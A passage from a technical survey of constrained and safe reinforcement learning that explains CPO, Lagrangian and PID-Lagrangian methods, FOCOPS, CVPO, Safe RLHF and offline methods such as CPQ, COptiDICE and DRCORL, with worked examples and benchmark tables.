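An agent that starts at p = 0.9 is in a different position, since the trust region reaches down only to 0.86 and every policy inside it breaks the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest:

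θ = θ_k − √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b.

Six such recovery steps bring p down to 0.56, from where an ordinary update can reach 0.5.

After either kind of step, CPO runs a backtracking line search, which shortens the proposed step until the new policy passes the surrogate cost test and the divergence test on the recorded samples. The search detects errors from the linear and quadratic approximations, but not errors in the surrogate itself, because all the samples come from the old policy.

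### What the cost bound guarantees

If an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

κ + √(2δ) · γε_c / (1 − γ)².

The bound follows from the previous one, because the average of D_TV is at most √(δ/2) when the average KL divergence is at most δ. It holds for any class of policies, including neural networks. But it only limits how far each policy's cost can exceed κ, and does not keep the cost below κ.

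With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 1,400 times ε_c. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost return above 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_c is below about 0.07. CPO's practical value therefore depends on how accurate the surrogate usually is, which only experiments can show.

The computed update also differs from the one in the proof. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error in CPO: the finite number of sampled trajectories, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the inexact inversion of H. The guarantee does not cover recovery steps, because CPO takes them when it finds no feasible update. Achiam and colleagues anticipated such errors. As a safety margin, they increased the cost of each state by a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an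 unsafe state soon afterwards.

In its developers' own tests, CPO held the cost close to the limit in every environment. In the Circle task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region, and in the Gather task they collected apples while avoiding bombs. A fixed penalty was much harder to set. For a four-legged robot in the Circle task, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to very high costs, but with a coefficient of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward. CPO exceeded the limit only slightly even without the safety margin, and adding the margin removed almost all of the excess.

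### Lagrangian methods and oscillating cost

CPO's main rival is simpler. A Lagrangian method takes a gradient step on J(π) − λJ_c(π) to improve the policy, then adjusts the price of cost by

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_c(π) − κ)),

where K_I is a learning rate, and repeats. As the previous section explained, exact maximisation for the best λ gives the right value because the duality gap is zero. But a single gradient step is far from exact maximisation, and the policy and the price keep chasing each other.

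*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the resulting oscillations with control theory. The update makes λ a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. λ is then too high, and the cost falls well below the limit. λ declines until it is too low, and the cost rises again.

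The slow/fast problem is a particularly bad case. The gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to p is 6 − λ, so with small steps p changes at a rate a(6 − λ), where a is the policy's learning rate, and λ changes at a rate K_I(p − 0.5). Combining the two gives

p″ = −aK_I(p − 0.5),

which is the equation of a spring without friction. If λ starts at its correct value of 6 and p starts at 0.6, then p swings between 0.6 and 0.4 for ever. The average cost is exactly 0.5, but half of the policies along the way break the limit. The friction in such a system comes from the curvature of the return and the cost, and here both are straight lines in p. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the continual switching and make it part of the deployed system. Anyone who needs a single fixed policy has to damp it.

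Convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. They propose setting λ by the standard formula for an industrial controller, with proportional, integral and derivative terms (PID):

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂).

Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running total of Δ, which the method never lets fall below 0. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or 0 if the cost fell. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method.

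In the slow/fast problem, the proportional term turns the equation into

p″ = −aK_I(p − 0.5) − aK_P p′.

The last term, the derivative, damps the oscillation, and p now settles at 0.5. It reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit, but it does not resist a falling one. The integral term is still necessary because the multiplier must be 6 at the optimum, where Δ and ∂ are both 0, and only the running total can keep it there.

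Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on simulated robots, including a four-legged one called Doggo. With integral control alone, a larger K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but also lowered the return because λ jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I. In a Doggo task with a cost limit of 200, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot. Separately, they rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which kept learning nearly identical when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1 or 10.

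Sootla and colleagues found less benefit from the PID method. In an appendix to *Saute RL*, they report no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after much tuning. On their Car Goal task, both methods had an average return of 2.91. The PID method had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher cost at the 99th percentile of episodes (83 against 64). Neither method converged on a robot-arm task. Stooke and colleagues measured somewhat different things, concentrating on violations totalled over all of training and on sensitivity to K_I, where damping should help most.

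### The 2019 Safety Gym comparison

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in November 2019. They combined three robots (Point, Car and Doggo), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles into 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 25 in every environment.

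The experiments compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two standard algorithms that ignore costs in their original form. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million, with three random seeds each. In the table, a return of 1 equals that of unconstrained PPO, and a violation of 1 means the final cost exceeds the limit by as much as unconstrained PPO's does.

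| Environments | CPO return | CPO violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian violation | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.240 | 0.026 |
| Fewer obstacles | 0.946 | 0.757 | 0.509 | 0.024 | 0.354 | 0.034 |
| More obstacles | 0.621 | 0.428 | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.126 | 0.019 |
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.348 | 0.054 |
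| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.373 | 0.004 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.021 |

CPO's policies exceed the cost limit by a wide margin, so their higher returns are not better estimates of the constrained optimum. With Doggo, they exceed the limit by more than unconstrained PPO does and earn only about half the return. The Lagrangian policies nearly satisfy the limit, so their returns are roughly valid lower bounds on the optimum, but some of these bounds are probably very loose. With Doggo, for example, unconstrained agents learned to walk, while the Lagrangian agents earned almost no return. Ray and colleagues conclude that these tasks need better constrained algorithms.

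The result contradicts the 2017 experiments, in which CPO controlled cost better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues infer that CPO's approximation errors matter more in these harder environments. They also left out the original CPO's learned safety margin and tuned every algorithm by hand. They warn that their results do not show the best each class of algorithm can do. Their comparison is therefore good evidence against plain CPO in these environments, but weaker evidence against trust regions in general.

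### Reweighting the old policy

CPO needs its linear and quadratic approximations because it optimises the parameters of a network. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), a method by Zhang and colleagues, first finds the best new policy among all policies, whether or not a network can represent it, and then fits the network to that policy.

The first step has an exact solution. In each state, the Lagrangian of CPO's trust-region problem is

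Σₐ π(a | s)[A(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)] − η Σₐ π(a | s) log(π(a | s)/π_k(a | s)),

plus terms that do not depend on π. The first sum is linear in the action probabilities and the second is convex, so any point where the derivative is zero is the maximum. Setting the derivative for each action to zero, with a constant ζ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, gives

A(s, a) − λA_c(s, a) − η[log(π(a | s)/π_k(a | s)) + 1] − ζ = 0.

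Solving for π gives

π(a | s) = π_k(a | s) · exp([A(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)]/η) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. (Zhang and colleagues write λ for the quantity called η here and ν for the price of cost.) The new policy is the old one with extra weight on actions that earn more reward than their cost is worth. The multiplier η acts as a temperature, and the higher it is, the closer the new policy stays to the old one. Since an advantage differs from the action-value Q only by an amount that is the same for every action in the state, Q − λQ_c gives exactly the same policy.

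The formula also removes the ties described in the previous section, which arise in the slow/fast problem at λ = 6. With the KL term, each pair of values for λ and η > 0 gives a single policy, because the update multiplies the odds of choosing fast by exp((6 − λ)/η). If the old policy has p = 0.1, its odds are 1 to 9, so this factor must be 9 for the new policy to reach p = 0.5. At η = 1.5, that requires λ ≈ 2.7. The required λ rises towards 6 as the old policy approaches p = 0.5.

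Solving for the two multipliers, η and λ, would require summing or integrating over all actions, so FOCOPS fixes η by a search before training and updates λ during training as an ordinary Lagrangian method does. This could bring the oscillation back in the slow/fast problem. To fit the network, FOCOPS uses gradient descent to reduce the KL divergence from the network to the ideal policy, ignoring sampled states in which the network has already moved too far. The closed form holds when the current policy is feasible, a condition from the original theorem that *CSPO* (2026), a later constrained method, repeats in its account of FOCOPS. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, some agents started outside the limit, and the rising λ brought them back.

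Those experiments used six walking robots with a speed limit set at half the speed of an agent trained without a limit. The table gives the average return over ten seeds, with the cost in brackets.

| Robot (cost limit) | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.1) | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,586 (107.8) | 1,291 (98.8) | 1,830 (102.8) |
| HalfCheetah (152.0) | 1,471 (150.1) | 1,622 (164.9) | 1,141 (151.5) | 1,612 (152.4) |
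| Hopper (82.8) | 1,167 (80.4) | 750 (87.6) | 1,434 (81.3) | 1,953 (81.8) |
| Humanoid (20.1) | 3,953 (15.8) | 4,062 (19.2) | 471 (18.9) | 4,530 (18.6) |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 20 (23.9) | 21 (28.6) | 30 (24.7) | 32 (25.3) |
| Walker2d (81.9) | 1,040 (78.1) | 1,153 (80.8) | 2,074 (81.7) | 2,486 (81.3) |

Here CPO stayed within the limit on all six tasks, unlike in Safety Gym, so its reliability depends heavily on the environment. The table also shows how loose a lower bound can be. On Walker2d, CPO found a feasible policy with a return of 1,040, and FOCOPS found one with 2,486 under the same limit. An estimate based only on CPO would have been less than half the return FOCOPS achieved. These experiments do not rule out that FOCOPS also stopped far short of the optimum.

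Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CVPO), reach the same exponential formula from a different starting point. They treat high reward as an event that has been observed and infer which feasible actions probably led to it. The practical difference from FOCOPS is that CVPO computes both multipliers at each update, by minimising

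λκ + ηε + η · E_s[log E_a exp([Q(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)]/η)]

over λ ≥ 0 and η ≥ 0, where ε is the cap on the KL divergence and the actions a come from the old policy. This is the dual of the update problem. It is convex and has only two unknowns, and with continuous actions CVPO estimates the inner average from a sample of them. In the slow/fast problem with ε = 0.1 and a start at p = 0.1, the solution is λ = 0 and η ≈ 5.3, which moves p to 0.26. The price is zero because the cap on divergence stops the policy before the cost limit does. Two updates later, p reaches 0.5.

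The network then learns to imitate the reweighted actions through ordinary supervised learning. CVPO can also reuse experience from earlier policies, because it needs only estimates of Q and Q_c. Liu and colleagues claim that it satisfies constraints better than the baselines and is up to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than methods that discard old data.

The exact solution depends on the accuracy of the estimates it uses, and the cost constraint in CVPO is itself an approximation. It averages Q_c over all the states the agent visits, whereas the limit applies to the expected cost from the start of an episode. The two agree if costs arrive at a steady rate. If the only cost is 1 at the first step and γ = 0.99, the true cost return is 1, but the average over visited states, weighted by discounted time, is 0.01, so the constraint is too loose. Costs that come late in an episode make it too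 strict.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers of language models have used the same mathematics to balance helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then fine-tuned a language model with a Lagrangian method that adjusts λ during training. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the alternating updates with the exponential formula. Because the penalty for departing from the original model stays fixed, they could find the best λ from that model's answers before any fine-tuning, and then train once. Both methods limit the average cost that the cost model predicts, so harms that the cost model misses don't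 count towards the limit. The penalty also makes the target the best policy near the original model, which may earn less than J*(κ).

### Staying within the limit while learning

All of these methods can break the limit during training. Work in 2025 and 2026 has produced stronger guarantees, but they require stronger assumptions. Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), by Vignola and colleagues, keeps every policy the agent runs within the expected-cost limit with high probability. CPO is designed to control the error from moving between policies and takes the estimated advantages as given, whereas SBSRL addresses uncertainty about how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

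SBSRL learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics and samples many complete versions of the dynamics from it. It then searches for a policy whose expected cost is below a tightened limit in every version. If at least one version is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy is also safe in reality. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the agent can certify policies that earn more reward.

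The slow/fast problem shows why such an agent also has to explore. Suppose it initially knows only that the expected cost of fast is at most 2. It can then certify p = 0.25, for a return of 5.5. If it tries fast often enough to lower that bound to 1.2, it can certify p = 0.42, for a return of 6.5. An agent that never tried fast would stay at a return of 4, although the optimum is 7. SBSRL requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of information, so the agent follows the most rewarding safe policy unless that policy would provide too little information. Vignola and colleagues contrast this with ActSafe, a 2025 method that explores first and pursues reward later, and with a 2026 method that adds an exploration bonus to the reward. They argue that ActSafe may give up reward early on and that bonuses are often sensitive to tuning.

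Under its assumptions, SBSRL finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. The certified return is then a lower bound that approaches J*(κ), a guarantee that none of the methods from 2017 to 2022 provides. The assumptions are demanding because the agent needs a prior model with a known error bound and a starting policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics the bound allows.

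The proof can also require very many sampled versions, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With four state variables, an error bound of 2 and a value of 1 for the term that measures how hard the true dynamics are to match, 95% confidence requires about 490,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this bound on the number of samples can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice. For high-dimensional tasks, including Safety Gym, they replace the probabilistic model in the proof with an ensemble of neural networks, and the evidence for safety on these tasks is experimental.

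## Learning from a fixed dataset with cautious value estimates, 2019 to 2022

An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot test a doubtful estimate, so a mistake about what is achievable shows up only after deployment.

### The maximum over unrecorded actions

Most value-based methods learn Q by the Bellman backup. For each recorded step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′, they move Q(s, a) towards the target

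r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The step comes from the data, but the maximum includes out-of-distribution actions, which the dataset does not contain in that state. The network has to extrapolate their values. Some of its guesses are too high and some are too low, and the maximum selects those that are too high.

Suppose ten unrecorded actions are each worth 5, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten estimates averages about 6.5, even though each estimate is right on average. The backup passes this excess on to earlier states. If taking the maximum adds 1 in every state, the excess in Q converges to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99.

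Many methods replace the maximum with an action drawn from the current policy. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the problem remains, because training the policy to maximise Q draws it towards actions with erroneously high values.

### Why errors in cost do more damage

As the example of 25 fast episodes in the first section showed, a cost estimate that is too low leads the learner to exceed the cost limit. Errors in estimated reward are less harmful. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) observe in *COptiDICE* that these errors need not be uniform across actions, as long as they leave the order of the actions unchanged.

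In the slow/fast problem, a learner that overestimates the reward of both actions by 2 values slow at 6 and fast at 12, but it still finds the optimal policy, with λ = 6 and p = 0.5. A learner that underestimates the cost of both actions by 0.2 estimates a policy's expected cost as p − 0.2. It therefore settles at p = 0.7, where the true expected cost is 0.7, above the limit of 0.5. At p = 0.6, the true cost already exceeds the limit and λ should rise, but the estimated cost is 0.4, so λ falls and the agent chooses fast more often.

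A learner can choose the right policy despite some reward errors and still have the wrong value estimate. The first learner follows the optimal policy, but its estimate of the best return is 9 instead of 7. Errors on out-of-distribution actions are also rarely uniform, so they can change how the actions rank.

Estimated costs tend to be too low for the same reason that estimated rewards tend to be too high. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, note that the minimum of several noisy estimates is too low on average even when each estimate is unbiased. A policy trained to choose low-cost actions therefore selects those whose cost the network has underestimated.

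### Fitted values and multiplier updates

In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) present what they believe is the first method for learning constrained policies from a fixed dataset. The method follows the Lagrangian approach and estimates every quantity from the data.

Each round starts with a multiplier λ. Fitted Q iteration learns a policy for the penalised reward r − λc. It computes the Bellman target for every recorded step, fits a new Q to these targets by ordinary regression, and repeats. Fitted Q evaluation then estimates the policy's return and cost separately, using the same regression but with the policy's own action in place of the maximum over actions. If the estimated cost is above the limit, λ rises, up to a cap B, and if it is below, λ falls. The method returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds and draws one at the start of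 each episode. This mixture also resolves the ties described earlier.

The algorithm stops when its estimated upper and lower bounds on the best return differ by less than a tolerance ω. The upper bound comes from the best policy for the average multiplier, and the lower bound comes from the mixture. But both bounds depend on the same extrapolated values, so they can be close together and still be wrong.

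Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mixture's return falls short of the optimum by at most

ω + (4 + B) · γ/(1 − γ)³ · (√β · ε + 2γ^(K/2) · V),

where K is the number of regressions in each fit, V bounds the penalised reward of a single step, and ε shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. A similar bound limits the excess cost. At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ)³ is about a million, so the theorem says that the method eventually succeeds but is no guide to how much data a real task needs.

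The coefficient β measures how much more often other policies could visit a state-action pair than it appears in the data. If the data never contain an action that some policy could reach, β is infinite. The guarantee therefore does not cover the out-of-distribution actions that cause the problem. The proof also assumes that the regression can represent every Bellman target exactly.

Le and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with holes in it. The dataset had 5,000 trajectories, and the limit on the probability of falling into a hole was 0.1, about three quarters of the behaviour policy's rate. The learned policy met the limit and matched the return of an agent trained by interaction without the limit. This is a mild test because falling into a hole also ends the episode without reward, so safety and reward hardly conflict. The second task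 was a racing game with image inputs and 12 actions. The agent had to limit its braking and stay near the centre of the lane. From about 1,500 trajectories, the method learned a mixture of policies that satisfied both limits and drove about as well as an unconstrained agent.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues argue that the coverage assumption usually fails in robotics, where actions are continuous and high-dimensional. They also argue that when some of the data come from unsafe policies, as in the first section's example, the obvious remedy can impose contradictory requirements, because it keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy while a Lagrangian penalty enforces the cost limit. Discarding the unsafe data also discards the steps with high reward.

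Their method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), does not require the policy to match the data. It instead makes unfamiliar actions look too costly to take. It trains two critics, which are networks that estimate Q for reward and Q_c for cost. The cost critic minimises

E[(Q_c(s, a) − target)²] − α · E[Q_c(s, a′)],

where the first average is over recorded steps and the second is over unfamiliar actions a′ in recorded states. The second term pushes up the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, and CPQ raises α until that cost exceeds 1.5 times the limit. To decide which actions are unfamiliar, CPQ trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses recorded actions into short codes and reconstructs them. Codes of recorded actions roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and CPQ treats an action as unfamiliar if its code departs too far from that distribution.

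The reward critic then backs up value only through actions that pass a cost test. Its target is

r + γ · E[1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ) · Q(s′, a′)],

where the indicator 1(·) is 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises the same filtered value. An action that fails the test counts as worth 0, which is pessimistic because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative.

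A large enough α provably lifts the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the limit κ. The proof requires each of these actions to have some probability, however small, under the behaviour policy, so it does not cover actions entirely absent from the data. A second theorem states that the critic's estimate of the policy's cost ends up within the limit. If that estimate is too low, the true cost can still exceed κ.

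The experiments used three simulated walking robots with a limit on total motor torque. Half of the two million recorded steps came from a safe policy trained with CPO and half from an unsafe policy trained with PPO. CPQ satisfied the limit and earned more reward than Lagrangian versions of BCQ and BEAR, two offline methods that keep the policy near the recorded actions. In BEAR, the multipliers for cost and for staying near the data rose alternately and outweighed the reward. Le and colleagues' 2019 method diverged on all three robots. Xu and colleagues attribute this to errors on out-of-distribution actions, although they also had to adapt the method to continuous actions, for which it was not designed.

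### Reweighting the recorded data

COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, avoids asking for the value of an unrecorded action at all. It starts from the linear program over occupancy measures and subtracts a penalty for departing from the data:

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − α Σ d_D(s, a) f(d(s, a)/d_D(s, a)),

subject to the cost limit and the flow constraints. Here d is the policy's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1, d_D is the distribution of the data, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The unknown is the ratio w(s, a) = d(s, a)/d_D(s, a), which states how much more often the best policy would take a recorded action than the data do.

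The Lagrangian has a multiplier λ for the cost limit and a multiplier ν(s) for each flow constraint. Lee and colleagues show that the best ratio then has an explicit formula. For f(w) = ½(w − 1)², it is

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/α), with e(s, a) = r − λc + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

The quantity e is an advantage computed from the penalised reward, with ν as the value function. Substituting the formula leaves a single convex problem in λ and ν, which replaces the separate and often unstable updates of a critic, a policy and a multiplier. A policy network then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by w.

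Suppose that 10% of the episodes in a slow/fast dataset are fast. With α = 1, COptiDICE gives fast episodes a weight of 5 and slow ones a weight of 0.56, so the weighted share of fast episodes, p, is 0.5, which is the true optimum. With α = 2.7, the weights are 3 and 0.78, so p is only 0.3 and the return is 5.8. COptiDICE therefore estimates the best return among policies near the data, and a larger α keeps the policy closer to the data.

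This version still uses a plain estimate of the cost and often exceeded the limit in the experiments. The full method therefore replaces the estimate with an upper bound, which is the highest cost under any reweighting of the samples that stays within a KL divergence ε of the original data and respects the flow constraints. For the 25 fast episodes of the first section, 10 of which cost 2, the plain estimate is 0.8. Applied to these episodes alone, ε = 0.02 raises the estimate to the true value of 1. With ε = 0.15 the estimate is about 1.34, so p falls to 0.37 and the return to 6.2. Lee and colleagues prove that the formulas are correct, but they do not prove that the learned policy meets the limit.

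The COptiDICE experiments used 10,000 randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1 and between 10 and 2,000 recorded trajectories. A learner that estimated the transition probabilities and solved the resulting linear program broke the limit badly when data were scarce. Staying near the data helped when the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, which is below the limit. When its cost was 0.11, staying near the data kept the learned policy above the limit. Only the version with the upper bound on cost generally satisfied the limit in that case, though it had a lower return on small datasets. On simulated robots, COptiDICE again broke the limit less than the alternatives and had a much higher return than plain imitation when 80% of the recorded trajectories were safe.

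### How CPQ and COptiDICE fared later

Guo and colleagues compared both methods with their own, DRCORL, on robots that are rewarded for running but have a speed limit. The data come from DSRL, a package of standard datasets described in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In the table, a return of 0 is the lowest in the dataset and 1 is the highest. The number in brackets is the cost, which is over the limit if it is above 1.

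| Robot | BCQ-Lagrangian | CPQ | COptiDICE | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (8.40) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.99 (11.41) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.71 (14.7) | 0.61 (0.00) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.14 (7.84) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker2d | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.12 (2.34) | 0.74 (0.30) |

CPQ's design allows both low reward and violations of the cost limit. On Ant, it earns less reward than the worst recorded trajectory, and on HalfCheetah, its cost is nearly 15 times the limit.

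CPQ can be too conservative even when every estimate is exact, because it applies the cost limit to each action separately, whereas the constraint applies to the whole policy. Fast has an expected cost of 1, which is above the limit of 0.5, so CPQ treats its value as 0 and always chooses slow. The return is 4, although the optimum is 7.

The extra cost on unfamiliar actions makes this worse because the Bellman backup spreads it to familiar ones. Suppose a recorded action costs 0.1 and leads to a state in which the policy takes an unfamiliar but harmless action with probability 0.6. If the critic estimates the unfamiliar action's cost at 0.75, the recorded action's estimate becomes 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55 (ignoring discounting), and it fails the test too. Xu and colleagues noticed that CPQ sometimes stayed below the limit because it had misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

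CPQ can also be unsafe, because it adds no margin to the estimated cost of actions that look familiar. If the critic estimates the cost of the fast action at 0.4, that action passes the test and the policy always chooses it, incurring twice the permitted cost. In a state where every action fails the test, all of them are valued at 0, so their values don't steer the policy toward the one with the lowest cost. When an unsafe action has a negative value, replacing that value with 0 makes the action look better than it is. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, so the HalfCheetah result remains unexplained.

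In Guo and colleagues' table, COptiDICE exceeds the cost limit on three of the four robots. Its upper bound applies to the reweighted data, and the network that imitates those data may behave differently. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports more broadly that methods of this family have not performed strongly on safe offline benchmarks, despite their theoretical appeal. Guo and colleagues tested only four tasks and developed a competing method, but their COptiDICE results are consistent with that observation.

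### Pessimistic critics and diffusion regularisation in 2025

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also overestimates cost, but applies its pessimism to examples of unsafe and unfamiliar states and actions. It trains a generator to produce these examples, then raises their estimated cost and lowers their estimated reward. The paper reports competitive results on DSRL and particularly good safety. But its analysis sets the reward penalty so that every safe action looks better than every unsafe one. In the slow/fast problem this again means always choosing slow, so the method's target is below J*(κ) whenever the best policy needs an occasional costly action.

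*Don't Trade Off Safety*, a NeurIPS paper by Guo and colleagues, presents Diffusion-Regularized Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning (DRCORL). The method first trains a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, to imitate the behaviour policy. Such a model can represent data from several quite different policies, but it is slow to use. DRCORL therefore trains a second, simpler policy that outputs an action in one pass, and penalises it for choosing actions that are unlikely under the diffusion model.

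DRCORL trains its reward critic with implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. Its cost estimates are pessimistic in two ways. First, the training objective pushes up cost estimates for the policy's own actions, whether or not they resemble actions in the dataset. Xu and colleagues had rejected this option because it harms performance when the actions do resemble those in the dataset. Second, DRCORL trains several cost critics and compares the cost limit with the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so disagreement among the critics raises the estimated cost.

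The main version of DRCORL has no multiplier. If the estimated cost is below κ − h⁻, the update follows the reward gradient, and if it is above κ + h⁺, the update reduces cost. Between the two margins, the update averages the two gradients after removing the part of each that opposes the other. In the slow/fast problem the two gradients are exact opposites, so the average is zero and p stops moving. If both margins are 0.1, the estimates are exact and there is no penalty for leaving the data, a learner that starts from a low p stops at about 0.4 and earns 6.4, while one that starts from a high p stops at about 0.6, slightly above the limit. The pessimistic cost estimate makes stopping above the limit less likely.

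Guo and colleagues prove that the policy's cost exceeds that of the behaviour policy by at most

(c_max + γε_b) · √(2ε_d) / (1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the largest cost of a single step, ε_b depends on the policy's cost advantages, and ε_d bounds the KL divergence between the two policies. This does not involve κ, so it cannot show that the limit holds if the behaviour policy was unsafe. Like CPO's bound, it is also very loose for γ near 1, because it has the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The case for DRCORL therefore rests on its experiments, where it met the limit on all four robots and also in tests with cost limits of 10, 20 and 30. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding violations altogether remains difficult.

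Researchers have since used learned cost values in other settings. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add reward and cost critics to the training of a sequence model and report better results than earlier methods on 38 DSRL tasks. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute some of the violations of interactive methods that reuse old data to biased cost estimates, so such bias is not only a problem with fixed datasets. Some methods seem to need a less accurate cost critic than others. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, violations rose only slightly when the cost critic was trained for 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps.

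## Expectile and quantile regression and advantage weighting

CPQ estimates the cost of unrecorded actions and then raises those estimates as a precaution. Other methods evaluate only recorded actions and look for the best among them. Taking the maximum directly rarely works when states are continuous, because most states occur only once in the data and so have only one recorded action. These methods instead fit a network with a loss that favours high values and rely on the network to generalise between similar states.

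### Two asymmetric losses

Ordinary regression predicts the mean, because it squares errors in both directions and weights them equally. Expectile regression changes the weights. For a random variable X and a level τ between 0 and 1, the τ-expectile is the number m that minimises

E[|τ − 1(X < m)| · (X − m)²],

where 1(X < m) is 1 if X is below m and 0 otherwise. Samples above m therefore have weight τ and samples below it have weight 1 − τ. The τ-quantile is the number q that minimises the same expression with absolute errors in place of squared ones:

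E[|τ − 1(X < q)| · |X − q|].

Setting the derivative of the first loss to zero gives the condition for an expectile,

τ · E[max(0, X − m)] = (1 − τ) · E[max(0, m − X)],

which at τ = 0.5 is the condition for the mean. For the quantile loss and a continuous distribution, the condition is τ · Pr(X > q) = (1 − τ) · Pr(X < q), or simply Pr(X < q) = τ. A quantile depends only on how many samples lie on each side of it, whereas an expectile also depends on how far away they are.

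Both statistics approach the largest possible value as τ goes to 1. Suppose X takes its largest value x* with probability p, and its smallest value is x₀. In the expectile condition, the left side is at least τp(x* − m) and the right side is at most (1 − τ)(x* − x₀), so

x* − m ≤ (1 − τ)/(τp) · (x* − x₀).

The right side vanishes as τ approaches 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) proves that the expectile converges to x* for any bounded random variable. The quantile equals x* once τ exceeds 1 − p.

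The bound also shows that estimating a rare maximum requires a very high τ. If 1% of samples have a high value and the rest share a low one, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is only 8% of the way from the low value to the high one. At τ = 0.99 it is halfway. The quantile stays at the low value until τ passes 0.99, then jumps to the high value.

### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, alternates between two regressions. The first fits V(s) to the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions. The second fits Q(s, a) to the ordinary mean of

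r + γV(s′)

over the recorded next states s′. Neither step evaluates an unrecorded action. At τ = 0.5, V is the value of the behaviour policy. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value achievable with actions that the behaviour policy takes with positive probability, assuming unlimited data and a network that can fit any function.

This limit is an optimum over supported actions, which differs from the optimum over policies near the data. The first includes policies that always choose a rare recorded action, which a cap on divergence from the behaviour policy would exclude.

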